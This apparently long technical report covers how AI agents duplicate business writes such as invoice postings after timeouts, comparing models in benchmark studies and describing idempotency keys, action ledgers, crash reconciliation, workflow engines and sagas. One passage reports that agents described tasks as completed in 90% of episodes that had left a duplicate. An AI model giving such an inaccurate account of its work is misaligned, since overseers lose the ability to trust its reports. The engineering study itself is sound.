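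The study covers 25,930 episodes, nine models and three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Li graded each episode against a record of every change that took effect, and counted a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it. These are the shares of episodes with a duplicate when each model ran in a minimal harness:

| Model | Reply lost, misleading 500 or partial batch | Request still in progress (90 seconds) |
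|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% |

Li groups the first six as frontier models. When the only fault was a lost reply, they duplicated the write in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always searched before resending. MAI-Code and GPT-5.4 mini duplicated it in 18%. The frontier models duplicated the write in 56% of episodes when the request was still in progress, and in 74% under double delivery.

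The 74% figure mostly reflects Limbo's tools. Eight of the nine models scored 74% or 75%, because a double delivery produces no error for a model to react to, and only a key sent in advance or a write that is naturally safe to repeat can prevent the duplicate. A company where more of the tools accept keys would see a lower figure, whichever model it used.

The in-progress cases illustrate the first proposition. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 published an announcement on LinkedIn, got a timeout, listed the recent posts, did not find the announcement and published it again. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the first attempt. On the same task, GPT-6 Astra asked the simulated operator for help, and the announcement went out once. Astra's 25% is the best result in that column, though the uncertainty range is wide (13% to 42%).

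Some agents waited before resending, but they allowed only for the delay in search results, not for the delay in the request itself. All 123 that waited at least a minute still produced a duplicate, nearly always on services with slow searches. For example, an email request might time out after 30 seconds on a service whose Sent folder lags by 120 seconds. If the agent waits another 120 seconds, its search at second 150 shows only messages sent before second 30. If the original email goes out at second 90, it won't appear in the folder until second 210.

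Frontier models' writes led to fewer duplicates with no search (13%) than with an immediate search (28%) or a delayed one (31%). Agents that could not check asked the operator in 87% of episodes, whereas those that could check trusted an empty result. Li concludes that a search that doesn't show pending changes is worse than no search. That conclusion depends on an operator who saw the true state of every failed write and answered within 15 simulated minutes. Having no search would look less attractive if agents had to ask a busy accounts department instead.

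### How long is long enough to wait

Waiting works well when the maximum delay is short and known. With the fixed 90-second delay, a harness that waited 120 seconds before searching achieved exactly-once results in 99% of episodes, but the average episode took 3.8 minutes instead of 2.9. With a 60-second wait, 43% of episodes had exactly-once results.

Real queues can have a few very long delays, and Li modelled these with a log-uniform distribution between 40 seconds and two hours. In such a distribution every doubling of the delay is equally likely, so as many requests take between one and two hours as take between 40 and 80 seconds. The share still in progress after *W* seconds is

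ln(7200 / *W*) / ln(180),

where 180 is the ratio of the longest delay to the shortest. After ten minutes this gives ln(12) / ln(180), or about 48%. After an hour it is ln(2) / ln(180), about 13%. Getting below 1% takes about an hour and 54 minutes, which is almost the whole range.

In the earlier example with 100 timeouts, the risk that a resend creates a duplicate would fall from 25% to about 14% after ten minutes and 4% after an hour, which is still a high risk for a payment of 12,400 euros.

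| Wait before searching | Still in progress, by the formula | Still in progress, in Limbo's cases | Exactly-once results | Average time per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 92% | 88% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 61% | 50% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 40% | 38% | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| 1 hour | 13% | 18% | 84% | 49.9 minutes |

The two middle columns differ because Limbo used only about 34 delays, so few that chance matters. With keys on every write, agents achieved 92% under the same delays, in 0.9 minutes. Li assumed the shape of the distribution, so a company should measure its own delays before copying any of these waiting times. An ERP system that holds postings until a nightly run would need a far longer wait.

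### Checking before every retry

A company can also take the decision away from the model by putting the check into code. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a wrapper around each tool that works as follows:

1. Send the write with an idempotency key.
2. If the reply is a clear success or a definite failure, return it to the agent.
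3. If the reply is ambiguous, wait a little and check whether the intended change is in the records.
4. If the change is there, return success. If it is missing, send the write again with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, go round again.
5. When the permitted attempts run out, return failure.

With one retry, the setting used in the experiments, the procedure as printed ends right after the second attempt and returns failure without reading the reply. Anyone who copies it should add a final check, because otherwise it may report failure to the agent for an invoice that is in the ledger.

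For invoices, the check requires a row with the right invoice number and amount, since a half-finished write can leave a row with fields missing. For invoice 7001, it should also compare the supplier, because two suppliers can each send an invoice with that number.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks: activating a customer with a welcome message, and recording an invoice. They simulated faults at three levels. From the lowest level to the highest, the chance of a timeout rose from 5% to 35%, delayed visibility from 5% to 25%, a partial write from 3% to 15%, and a conflict with another change from 2% to 10%. They ran each combination 25 times.

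| Fault level | Customer task: duplicates without wrapper | With wrapper | Invoice task: duplicates without wrapper | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

The improvement is large, but the comparison favors the wrapper because the researchers told the agent without it to retry directly, without checking anything, and to omit keys. With 25 runs per cell, 72% and 20% are 18 runs and 5 runs. The paper calls the reduction significant in every setting, but by its own figures the reduction in two of the six narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold.

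Oddly, 20% of runs still had duplicates. The key should have prevented them, so either the simulated tools did not enforce it or the key changed between attempts.

A separate test on the customer task, at the medium fault level, compared three versions. The version that retried blindly completed about 58% of tasks, with duplicates in about 42%. The full wrapper completed about 72%, with duplicates in 28%. A version that checked the records but never retried did at least as well as the full wrapper, completing 80% with duplicates in 20%. This result depends on the mix of faults. The simulated timeouts occurred after the server had begun or finished its work, so a retry was often unnecessary. If many requests were lost before reaching the server, an agent that never retries would leave more invoices unposted.

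Li included a version of this wrapper in Limbo, but it made almost no difference for strong models. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved exactly-once results in 77% of episodes with or without it. MAI-Code, which checks less on its own, rose from 59% to 62% with the wrapper.

### Model, harness or contract

For faults that an immediate search can resolve, Li attributes 53% of the explained variation in duplicates to the choice of model and 30% to the tool contract. For requests still in progress and double deliveries, the contract accounts for 81% and the model for 8%. These shares depend on which models and tools Li included, but the difference between the two kinds of fault is too large to come from that choice, and the first proposition predicts it.

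Li then changed the contract so that every write accepted a key, and left everything else alone. Agents used the keys in 98% of episodes, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4% overall. Li also tested a "guard", a small layer of code that attaches keys where the tool accepts them, checks the records before an identical retry and blocks repeats that it cannot check. The figures below are duplicate rates for four models together:

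| What happened | Ordinary tools | Ordinary tools with guard | Keys on every write | Keys with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply lost | 9% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Misleading HTTP 500 | 21% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Request still in progress | 61% | 68% | 9% | 7% |
| Batch partly executed | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 74% | 7% | 0% |

Without keys, the guard made results slightly worse for requests that were still in progress. The model was told that the guard would check before any identical retry, and GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator for help in 3% of these episodes instead of 12%. Its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71% because the guard's search could not find pending requests either. A model should not be told that a harness will run a check the harness cannot perform.

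Li estimated the limit for any such layer by giving one layer perfect knowledge, including of requests still in progress. It reached 87%, and nearly all the remaining duplicates came from writes without keys that were delivered twice.

The three production harnesses hardly differed from one another or from the minimal one, but one common harness setting did a lot of harm. When Li added automatic retries like those many client libraries perform by default, exactly-once results fell from 72% to 50%, because every lost reply led to a duplicate write before anything reached the model. AWS sample code for long-running workflows follows a safer rule by retrying a write that is harmless to repeat and turning retries off for a step that charges a card.

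Instructions and documentation also help, and they add almost no overhead. When Li removed the sentence asking for exactly-once execution, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults where a search could show whether the write had happened, mostly among the weaker models. In another test, removing the notes on search delays from the tool descriptions raised duplicates from 22% to 34%.

So the contract should come first, at least for writes that move money. The harness should attach the keys and retry other writes only when it can repeat them safely, and the model should be strong and have clear instructions. Models newer than those of September 2026 may well ask for help more often, as GPT-6 Astra already did, but they can't complete an unkeyed write exactly once unless there is a limit on how long the write can be delayed. However, Limbo's keys were ideal, in that they never expired and every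 service honoured them perfectly. The agents' final reports were no safeguard against duplicates, since the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes that had one.

### Building a key for invoice 7001

A sound key identifies one action that the clerk intends. It stays the same on every attempt at that action and differs from the key of every other intended action. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute theirs by hashing the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a "timestamp bucket", which is the time rounded to some interval. Hashing turns these into a short code that is always the same for the same inputs.

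The key stays fixed within one run of the wrapper, but it can change when the agent makes a fresh call for the same invoice. With one-hour buckets, an attempt at 15:58 and a retry at 16:03 fall into different buckets and get different keys, so the system posts the invoice again. A retry five minutes after the first attempt falls into a new bucket in one case out of twelve, and a retry the next morning always does.

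Longer buckets cause the opposite error. If the clerk wants two identical top-ups of 500 euros to a prepaid account on the same afternoon, a one-day bucket gives both the same key. The system then returns the first result for the second request, and the agent reports a second payment that never happened. No interval avoids both errors, because the time of a request doesn't show whether it is a retry.

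Amazon's engineers had the same problem with rented servers, because a customer may want two identical ones. In a passage quoted on Hypothesis, a site for annotating web pages, they say they prefer to have the caller supply a unique identifier, which makes the caller's intention clear.

The other items also cause trouble. The agent's identity changes if a second agent takes over the task, and the content of the request changes if the model rewords a description, which language models easily do. The model should not invent the key either. In ten trials in *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a harness returned an agent running Qwen3-32B to a point before a transfer it had already made. The agent repeated the transfer with a new reference number every time, and the simulated bank accepted all ten as new.

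AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends hashing the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the body of the request. This removes the clock, but a reworded description would still change the key. For invoice 7001, the harness or connector can use only facts that identify the debt:

- the company within the group that owes the money
- the action, "post supplier invoice"
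- the supplier's number in the ERP system
- the supplier's invoice number, 7001, and the invoice date, because some suppliers restart their numbering each year
- a counter that starts at 1 and goes up only when a person orders a second posting, for example after a reversal

The amount is deliberately left out of the key. If the model first posts 1,240 euros and then tries 12,400, both requests have the same key but different contents, so a good service will reject the second one and somebody will notice. If the key included the amount, the two requests would have different keys and the ledger would record both.

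Some actions, like the two top-ups, have no number of their own to identify them. For these, the harness should generate a random identifier when the clerk gives the instruction and save it before the first attempt. The payment company Stripe recommends random identifiers in its *Idempotent requests* documentation. AWS warns against generating a new random identifier at each retry, which is consistent with Stripe's advice.

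The key also has to reach the back-end system. The Model Context Protocol requires a new request identifier after a broken connection, so that identifier can't serve as the key, and the July 2026 revision adds no separate field for one. According to the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the protocol does not directly enforce idempotency, and developers may overlook it entirely. Whoever writes the connector therefore has to add the key as an argument of the posting tool. The harness should fill it in and overwrite anything the model supplies. In Limbo, agents retried requests still in progress with the original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or altered the key afterwards, for example by adding "-retry1".

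### What real keys guarantee

Keys in real products are weaker than the ones in Li's proof. In the older version of its API, Stripe may delete a key once it is 24 hours old, after which it treats a repeated request as new. An agent that times out on Friday and retries on Monday could therefore pay twice, even with a correctly constructed key.

Chargebee, a billing company, keeps idempotency keys for only 30 minutes, according to its *Idempotent requests*. By the formula above, about 27% of Limbo's long-tailed delays last longer than that. If a request were delayed that long before reaching the system that checks keys, a retry could succeed at once and the original could still go through later as a new request. Once a key has expired, the agent should treat the outcome as unknown and check the records.

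Stripe's older version also stores the first reply, even if it is a 500 error, and returns it to every retry. If that reply is an error, an agent that retries until it receives an acknowledgement would keep getting the same error until the key expired, so after a second identical error it should search for the payment instead. In the newer version, Stripe tries to finish the failed work and returns an updated reply.

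*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), still a draft in October 2026, proposes a common standard for idempotency keys. A service would have to publish how long its keys last, if they expire. It should answer 409 if the original request is still running, in which case the agent should wait and repeat the request unchanged. It should answer 422 if the same key arrives with different contents. For invoice 7001 that probably means a wrong amount, and the agent should stop and report it.

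### When an old system accepts no key

Most posting programs store some kind of reference, even if they have no field for a key. The connector can write the key, or a shortened form of it, into a text field that the ledger saves and can search. This doesn't prevent duplicate postings by itself, but it lets the agent check whether a posting of 12,400 euros to the same supplier is its own or a colleague's.

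The duplicate-invoice check described earlier can also help show whether a write happened. If the system refuses any second invoice with the same supplier and number, posting invoice 7001 again is safe, and a refusal means that an invoice with that number is already in the ledger. The agent should still compare that invoice's amount with the one it tried to post. The system must reject the duplicate, not just show a warning that the connector can override. The check must also work when two requests arrive together, since a program that searches first and posts afterwards may let both through. A database rule that makes the combination of supplier and invoice number unique prevents this.

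Failing that, a company can put a staging table in front of the old system. The connector writes each intended posting into the table under its key, and the database rejects a second row with the same key. A separate program then takes the rows one at a time and posts them. The agent can repeat its request any number of times, because if the row already exists, the only result is a message saying so.

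The posting program's call to the old system can still time out, so the table alone only moves the ambiguity from the agent to that program. The ambiguity disappears if the program can mark the row as done and post the invoice in the same transaction. This is often possible on a mainframe, for instance when the table and the ledger are both in Db2 and one CICS program updates them in a single unit of work. *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres* applies the same principle to web services that make all their changes in one database.

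If the transaction can't include the ledger, the program should record the key before it posts anything, and follow the same rules as the agent after a timeout. Its advantages over an agent are that it can wait for hours without a session ending and that it sends the same request every time.

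## Recording actions and recovering after a crash

A harness can also save each request before sending it. Otherwise a crash may erase the request, its key and its send time, and the rules for handling a timeout depend on all three.

### Why the conversation is an unsafe record

Many agents' only record of what they have done is the conversation, which consists of the instructions, tool calls and replies the model works from. The harness may save the conversation periodically as a checkpoint and load the latest checkpoint after a crash. But the conversation shows a posting as done only once the reply arrives. If the harness crashes after invoice 7001 is posted to the company's ledger but before the reply arrives, the saved conversation has no record of the posting.

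In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore agents. Some restore the conversation and task progress, some the agent's files, and some a whole virtual machine. None restores outside systems, and Wu and colleagues found no general mechanism that links a checkpoint to the effects an agent has had elsewhere. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves its state after each round of steps. If one step posts an invoice and then fetches a receipt, a crash during the fetch makes LangGraph run the whole step again, including the posting. LangGraph can also be set to "exit" mode, which saves only when the whole run ends, according to LangChain's *Durability*.

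An agent can also lose track of something it created when it crashes and restarts. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent requests a new cloud credential and crashes before saving the credential's identifier. After the restart it requests another, and the first stays active with nobody tracking it.

The restored agent does not repeat its old request word for word, either, as the bank-transfer experiment by Zheng and colleagues showed. Ten comparison trials without a restore produced no duplicates. Even in its least random mode, the model can word the request differently, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change its output.

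Even without a crash, an agent's conversation history can leave out actions that took effect. Some agents write a block of code that makes several calls. If the third call fails, the first two have already taken effect, but the agent receives only an error, rewrites the block and runs it again. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examined 13,988 runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, and found 1,897 failed blocks with at least one write before the failing line, or about one for every seven runs. Not every rerun does harm.

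*LedgerAgent* (2026) keeps a record outside the conversation and updates it only from successful reads. After a write, the agent therefore has to read the new state back instead of treating a success reply as proof that the write worked. However, because the record contains only what the agent has read, it has no entry for a write that is still pending.

### The action ledger, step by step

An action ledger is a durable record, kept outside the model, of every write that the harness intends, sends and confirms. It is separate from the company's own ledger, and the model cannot edit it. For invoice 7001, the harness goes through these steps:

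1. **Authorise.** Check that the agent may post this invoice and that any required approval exists. If not, stop here.
2. **Record the intent.** Save the full request, its idempotency key and the approval, and wait until the database has committed the entry.
3. **Mark as sent.** Change the entry's status to "sent", add the time, and wait for the commit again.
4. **Call.** Send the saved request to the ERP system.
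5. **Record the confirmation.** Save the document number and change the status to "confirmed", then pass the reply to the model. If the reply shows only that the system accepted the work, leave the status at "sent" until a read-back finds the invoice.

The harness must mark the entry as sent before it makes the call. If it did so afterwards, a crash in between would leave a posted invoice with the status "intended", and the restarted harness would send it again. If it marks the entry first, the worst case is an unsent invoice marked as sent, which requires only a check.

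| Status after a restart | What may have happened | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | Nothing went out through this harness | Starts at step 1 |
| Intended | Nothing went out | Checks the approval again, then continues at step 3 |
| Sent | Anything from nothing to a finished posting | Compares the entry with the company's ledger |
| Confirmed | The invoice is in the ledger | Returns the saved result without a new call |

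*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime (the software that runs an agent) that uses nearly the same steps. It checks permissions again just before the call, because an approval may have expired since the harness recorded the intent. After a restart, it never treats a missing reply, a timeout or a dead process as evidence that the write did not happen. If someone has built a way to query the other system, the runtime does so. Otherwise, it leaves the outcome as unknown.

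If a request covers 300 invoices that the ERP system can commit separately, each invoice needs its own entry, because a single entry for the batch could not show which ones were posted.

### A crash just after invoice 7001 is posted

Suppose the harness marks invoice 7001 as sent at 16:00:00. The ERP system commits the posting at 16:00:02 and assigns a document number. At 16:00:03, before the reply arrives, the machine running the harness loses power. It restarts at 16:10.

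Reconciliation now compares the action ledger with the company's records to settle what happened. Ordinary code should do this before the model resumes. It lists every entry marked "sent" without a confirmation, finds invoice 7001, and searches the company's ledger for that supplier and invoice number. The result determines what it does next:

- **Close.** The invoice is there with the right amount. The code saves the document number, marks the entry as confirmed and adds the result to the conversation, as if the reply had arrived normally.
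- **Resend.** The invoice is not there, and the time limit has passed. With the limits in the earlier example, an empty result has been reliable since 16:03. The code sends the saved request again with the same key.
- **Escalate.** The invoice is not there and the system has no known time limit, or the invoice is there with a different amount. A person takes over, and should block payment of invoice 7001 before the overnight job starts.

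Here the search finds the invoice and the code closes the entry. Without an action ledger, the restored agent would have an instruction to post invoice 7001 and no sign that it had already done so, so it would probably post the invoice again.

A power cut stops the old process, but the process may keep running if only its connection breaks. Restate warns that if its workflow engine loses the connection to a running step, the engine starts a new attempt while the old one continues to the end. The engine discards the old attempt's result, but any request the old attempt makes still goes out. If the harness can't be sure that the old process has stopped, it can't rely on the time in the entry, because the old process may send the request later.

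### What Xu measured

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how much each of these parts contributes. The runtime sent requests to a small database that stood in for a ticket system, and a separate record in that database showed which changes took effect. The requests added an alert, created or updated a ticket, or changed a case's state.

Xu injected ten classes of fault:

- an invalid authorisation
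- a crash after the runtime has reserved the action in the ledger
- a crash just before the change
- a lost or delayed reply
- a crash between the change and its confirmation
- a failure to save evidence of the result
- a failure to record completion
- a pause or hard stop
- a repeated request
- tampering with the saved evidence

The 7,513 trials on Windows and 7,513 on Linux compared four configurations and three ablations, which are versions of the full configuration with one part removed. The counts below are the same on both platforms.

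| Version | Repeated changes | Other main result |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest: no authorisation check, no durable record | 117 of 200 | Carried out 100 of 100 unauthorised actions |
| Authorisation check only | 117 of 200 | Blocked all 100 unauthorised actions |
| Authorisation check and an ordinary log | 117 of 200 | Blocked all 100 unauthorised actions |
| Full: action ledger, keys, reconciliation, sealed evidence | 0 of 200 | Recovered in 300 of 300 trials |
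| Full without the action ledger | 0 of 300 | Recovered in 200 of 300 trials |
| Full without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | Left 100 of 100 outcomes ambiguous |
| Full without sealed evidence | 0 of 100 | Detected 0 of 89 cases of tampering, against 89 of 89 |

The ordinary log did not prevent repeats, because the runtime did not check it before resending a request. There were still no repeats without the action ledger, because that version kept the keys and the database rejected any request whose key it had already processed.

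Preventing a duplicate therefore doesn't establish what happened. In the version without reconciliation, invoice 7001 would be in the books once, but the runtime couldn't show the clerk whether it was there. The clerk might then post it by hand, without the key, and create the duplicate that the key had prevented.

The score of 100 out of 100 partly reflects a design choice. Xu's runtime reports an unfinished action as ambiguous when it receives the same request again. It could have settled many of these cases without a search by resending the request with the same key to a system that returns the original result.

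A later set of trials covered lost and delayed replies in more detail. Each of the three simpler configurations repeated the change in 66 of 100 trials, while the full configuration never did. The 66 were all the trials that added alerts or updated tickets. The other 34 moved a case to a new state, and none produced a repeat because each request specified the state the case had to be in before the move, and the second request failed that check. An old system with no field for a key may still accept a condition like this.

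The full configuration had about one-seventh of the simplest one's throughput. On Linux, throughput fell from 319 operations a second to 42, and on Windows, where the data went to an external USB drive, it fell from 21 to 3. Even three a second is 10,800 an hour, far more than a single agent posting invoices is likely to need. The slowdown might be unacceptable in a system that handles every card payment for a large retailer.

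More worryingly, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved when Xu prevented the full configuration from saving evidence. It saves this evidence after the change and won't mark an action as complete without it. If the disk filled up just after invoice 7001 was posted, the invoice would be in the books while the action ledger still listed it as sent. Xu leaves the choice between stopping and proceeding to whoever runs the system. For payments, stopping is surely right, but somebody has to watch for entries that stay open.

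The 7,513 trials all reuse 96 model responses from 24 constructed cases, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. In the trials with lost or delayed replies, for example, the full configuration did better than the simplest in eight of 12 cases and equally well in the other four. One researcher wrote the runtime, the test database and the scoring. The results are good evidence that the parts work as designed, but weak evidence of how often they would help in a real company. A stronger model would not have changed the results, because Xu collected the responses beforehand and no model ran during the faults.

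The test database also honoured every key. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) tests a durable record of what an agent may do, and one of its tests used a receiving system that did not detect repeated requests. A crash between the change and its receipt led to a duplicate, despite the record. An action ledger controls what the harness sends, but only the receiving system can ensure that a repeated request takes effect only once.

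### Choosing the next step from incomplete evidence

Xu's runtime settles one action at a time. A crash during a longer task can leave several writes unsettled at once, and waiting to settle one may use up the time available for another. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the next step in that situation.

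The method separates the public record, which contains everything the agent has sent and received, from the hidden state, which is what has really happened in the other systems. It keeps a list of every hidden state that fits the public record. For invoice 7001 after a timeout, the list might be "posted", "lost" and "still in progress". When the agent takes an action *a* and observes a reply *o*, the list *B* changes to

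*B*′ = { *f*(*s*, *a*) : *s* in *B*, and *s* would have produced the reply *o* },

where *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows from *s* after the action. In words, the method removes every state that would have produced a different reply and updates the rest.

A check then allows an action only if it is safe in every state on the list. Suppose a search with no delay finds no invoice 7001, which leaves two possible states for the request, "lost" and "still in progress". Resending without a key would create a duplicate if the request is still in progress, so the check blocks it, even if that state has a probability of only 1%. Resending with a valid key is safe in both states, so the check allows it. The method certifies the task as complete only if the goal is met in every remaining state and no pending change could undo it.

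Zhu and colleagues tested this with two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, on simulated tasks. Each model faced the same 29 situations twice, once with the public evidence and once with that evidence plus a planner's recommendation for the next action. This gave 58 pairs of runs across the two models. The safety check applied in every run.

| | Evidence only | Evidence and planner's advice |
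|---|---|---|
| Certified completions | 9 of 58 | 30 of 58 |
| Actions the models proposed | 399 | 272 |
| Unsafe proposals that the check blocked | 317 | 123 |

The models completed 21 tasks with the advice that they failed without it, and the reverse never happened. The gain came from eight of the 19 task types, and the advice made no difference to the results on the other eleven. Each task allowed up to eight proposals, and without the advice the models used most of them on actions that the check blocked. Stronger models might need the advice less, since the best models in Li's Limbo study nearly always searched before resending.

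The planner also had information that no real operator would have. For each write, Zhu and colleagues gave it a list of the times at which the write might take effect, the outcome of every later attempt in each case, and the probability of each case. Only the case that had occurred was hidden. In an accounts department, this would mean knowing in advance that invoice 7001 would be posted either at once or after 90 seconds, and that a first retry would fail and a second would succeed. A real tool contract gives a time limit at best. If the true outcome is missing from the list, the check may allow a harmful action, although the method stops with an error when a reply fits no state on the list.

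A company probably doesn't need the planner. In a separate test on 37 situations without a language model, the planner completed 28, and so did each of three simpler procedures, including fixed rules based on what each tool guarantees. The planner took about 9.5 seconds of computing time in total to choose its actions, while the fixed rules took 0.14 seconds. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether advice from the fixed rules would help the models just as much.

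None of these procedures could certify completion in nine of the 37 situations, and they handed the task over in six of those nine. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a handover include the requests already made, the known effects, the possibilities still open, the work remaining and the actions still permitted. A harness could fill in most of this for invoice 7001 from the action ledger.

### What durable workflow engines guarantee

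A company can use a durable workflow engine instead of building all of this itself. The engine runs a program as a series of steps and saves the result of each. After a crash, it typically reruns the program from the beginning but returns the saved result for each finished step instead of repeating the work, as DBOS's *How Workflows Work* explains.

This leaves a gap between when a step takes effect and when the engine saves its result. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes a worker process that completes a payment and crashes just before reporting it. Temporal has no record of the payment, so it runs the step again. Microsoft warns that the same can happen in its Durable Functions, and AWS's *Idempotency and retries* warns that it can happen under the default setting of AWS's engine. LangChain tells developers who use LangGraph to make their workflows safe to repeat.

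| Engine | What it guarantees for a step that writes to an outside system | When the write can happen twice |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The workflow observes one completion, but the step may run several times | The worker crashes before reporting |
| DBOS | At least one attempt, and none after the result is saved | A crash comes before the result is saved |
| Microsoft Durable Functions | At least one run | A failure comes before the result is saved |
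| AWS, default setting | At least one run | Any interruption of the step |
| AWS, at-most-once setting without retries | At most one run | Not through the engine |
| Restate | A new attempt if the connection breaks | The old attempt is still running |

General descriptions can sound stronger than the detailed guarantees. DBOS says its workflows execute each function "exactly once", but it guarantees only at least one attempt for ordinary steps. AWS says its at-most-once setting without retries runs a step exactly once, but if the machine fails before sending the call, the step never posts the invoice.

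That AWS setting is still the closest match to an action ledger. Before running the code, the engine saves a record that the step is starting. If an interruption follows, it raises an error instead of running the step again. The workflow can respond by searching the company's ledger for invoice 7001, the reconciliation described above, but the engine doesn't do this search itself.

DBOS offers an exactly-once guarantee only for steps that save their result in the same database transaction as the write, as its *Transactional Steps* explains. The staging table described earlier uses the same approach. This guarantee can't cover an API call to an ERP system.

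The engines rely on idempotency keys for outside calls. Temporal suggests building the key from the identifiers of the workflow run and the step. That key stays the same after a crash, but if the clerk starts a second workflow for invoice 7001 the next morning, the run has a new identifier and the key no longer matches. The key recommended earlier for invoice 7001 avoids this problem.

These engines also expect a program to make the same calls in the same order each time it runs. *LogAct* (2026) argues that agents don't fit this, because a model chooses each action as it goes and many of its actions have no undo step defined in advance. A harness can deal with the first problem by saving each model reply as a step before acting on it. After a crash, the engine returns the saved tool call, with its original amount and reference, instead of asking the model for a new one. If the crash comes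 before the reply is saved, the model may choose differently, but no write based on the lost reply has gone out.

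## Undoing a partly completed business process

After a crash, a harness that has reconciled its action ledger can usually carry on with the task. But if a later step has failed permanently and the earlier steps have already taken effect, the harness has to undo work that other systems have committed.

### Why one rollback cannot cover the whole process

Suppose the agent handles invoice 7001 in four steps and releases the payment itself instead of leaving it to the overnight job. It posts the invoice in the ERP system, orders the bank to pay 12,400 euros, emails the supplier that the money is coming, and records the invoice against the purchase order in a separate purchasing system. Two-phase commit could join these steps into one transaction only if every system took part. A bank won't keep a payment provisional until a customer's purchasing system is ready to commit, and an email has no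 provisional state.

Even within a single database, long transactions delay other work and make deadlocks more likely. The database usually locks the records a transaction touches until it commits, so other transactions that need them must wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, cite an analysis in which the frequency of deadlocks grows with the fourth power of a transaction's size, so touching twice as many records would mean about 16 times as many deadlocks. An agent that pauses mid-transaction for an hour to wait for a manager's approval would hold its locks the whole time.

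An alternative is to commit each step as it finishes, but *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* points out that a rollback can't undo a committed step, even if someone later finds it was a mistake.

### How a saga works

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, a sequence of transactions T₁ to Tₙ that commit one at a time. Each transaction has a compensation, a later transaction that offsets its effect. The system guarantees that one of these two sequences runs:

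T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁ (for some *j* from 0 to *n* − 1)

If the purchasing system rejects the last step for invoice 7001, the full sequence is T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁. The rejected step changed nothing, so it needs no compensation.

A compensation reverses the effect of one step rather than restoring the old state. If a saga must cancel an airline seat reservation, it should subtract one from the number of reservations, because writing back the earlier number would erase bookings that other customers have made since. For the same reason, the compensation for invoice 7001 is a reversal posting of 12,400 euros, which doesn't change the supplier's other invoices. Other programs can read the half-finished work, so a report that runs between T₁ and C₁ will include the invoice.

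A system can also recover a saga forwards, by saving the saga's position and running the missing steps. If it saves the position before every step and never abandons the saga, it needs no compensations. This works only if each step eventually succeeds when repeated.

Compensations can fail too. If the cause is a bug or a missing file, running the compensation again will probably produce the same error, and the saga can neither go back nor finish. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest either providing a second version of the code that reaches the same result another way or having a programmer repair the compensation so that the saga can continue. They admit that manual repair is inelegant but consider it practical, because a waiting saga holds no locks. In a payment process, however, the supplier may spend the money during the wait.

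The system must also keep the code and inputs of every compensation in storage that survives a crash. An agent's action ledger is the natural place for the inputs, such as the document number for a reversal posting.

### How the kind of effect decides the order of steps

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, a runtime for agents, sort effects by what the runtime can still do about them. Applied to invoice 7001, their scheme looks like this:

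| Kind of effect | Example | If the process completes | If the process fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can wait until the end | An email that the harness has not sent yet | The harness sends it | The harness discards it |
| Can be offset | The invoice posting | It stands | The harness posts a reversal |
| Cannot be recalled | A payment that the bank carries out | The harness releases it at the end | The harness never releases it |

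Whether an action can be undone may change over time. The harness can delete a payment order before sending it, and the bank may cancel one before carrying it out, but after that the company needs the supplier's cooperation to reverse the payment. *POLAR* (2026) therefore gives each action a graded reversibility score instead of a yes or no. Little research on agents addresses this problem. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

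This leads to a safe order for most processes:

1. Make every check that changes nothing.
2. Carry out the steps that can be offset.
3. Carry out the step that cannot be recalled.
4. Leave for last only steps that the harness can repeat until they succeed.

### Invoice 7001 when the last step fails

Suppose the purchasing system refuses the invoice because the warehouse has sent the goods back. A retry won't help, and the company should not have paid. The harness starts compensating:

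- **C₃, the email:** The harness can't unsend it, so it sends a correction.
- **C₂, the payment:** The bank has already carried it out. The company can ask the supplier for a refund, which may take weeks, and the supplier may refuse.
- **C₁, the posting:** The harness reverses the invoice. The payment is still in the ledger, so the supplier's account now shows that the supplier owes the company 12,400 euros, which is correct.

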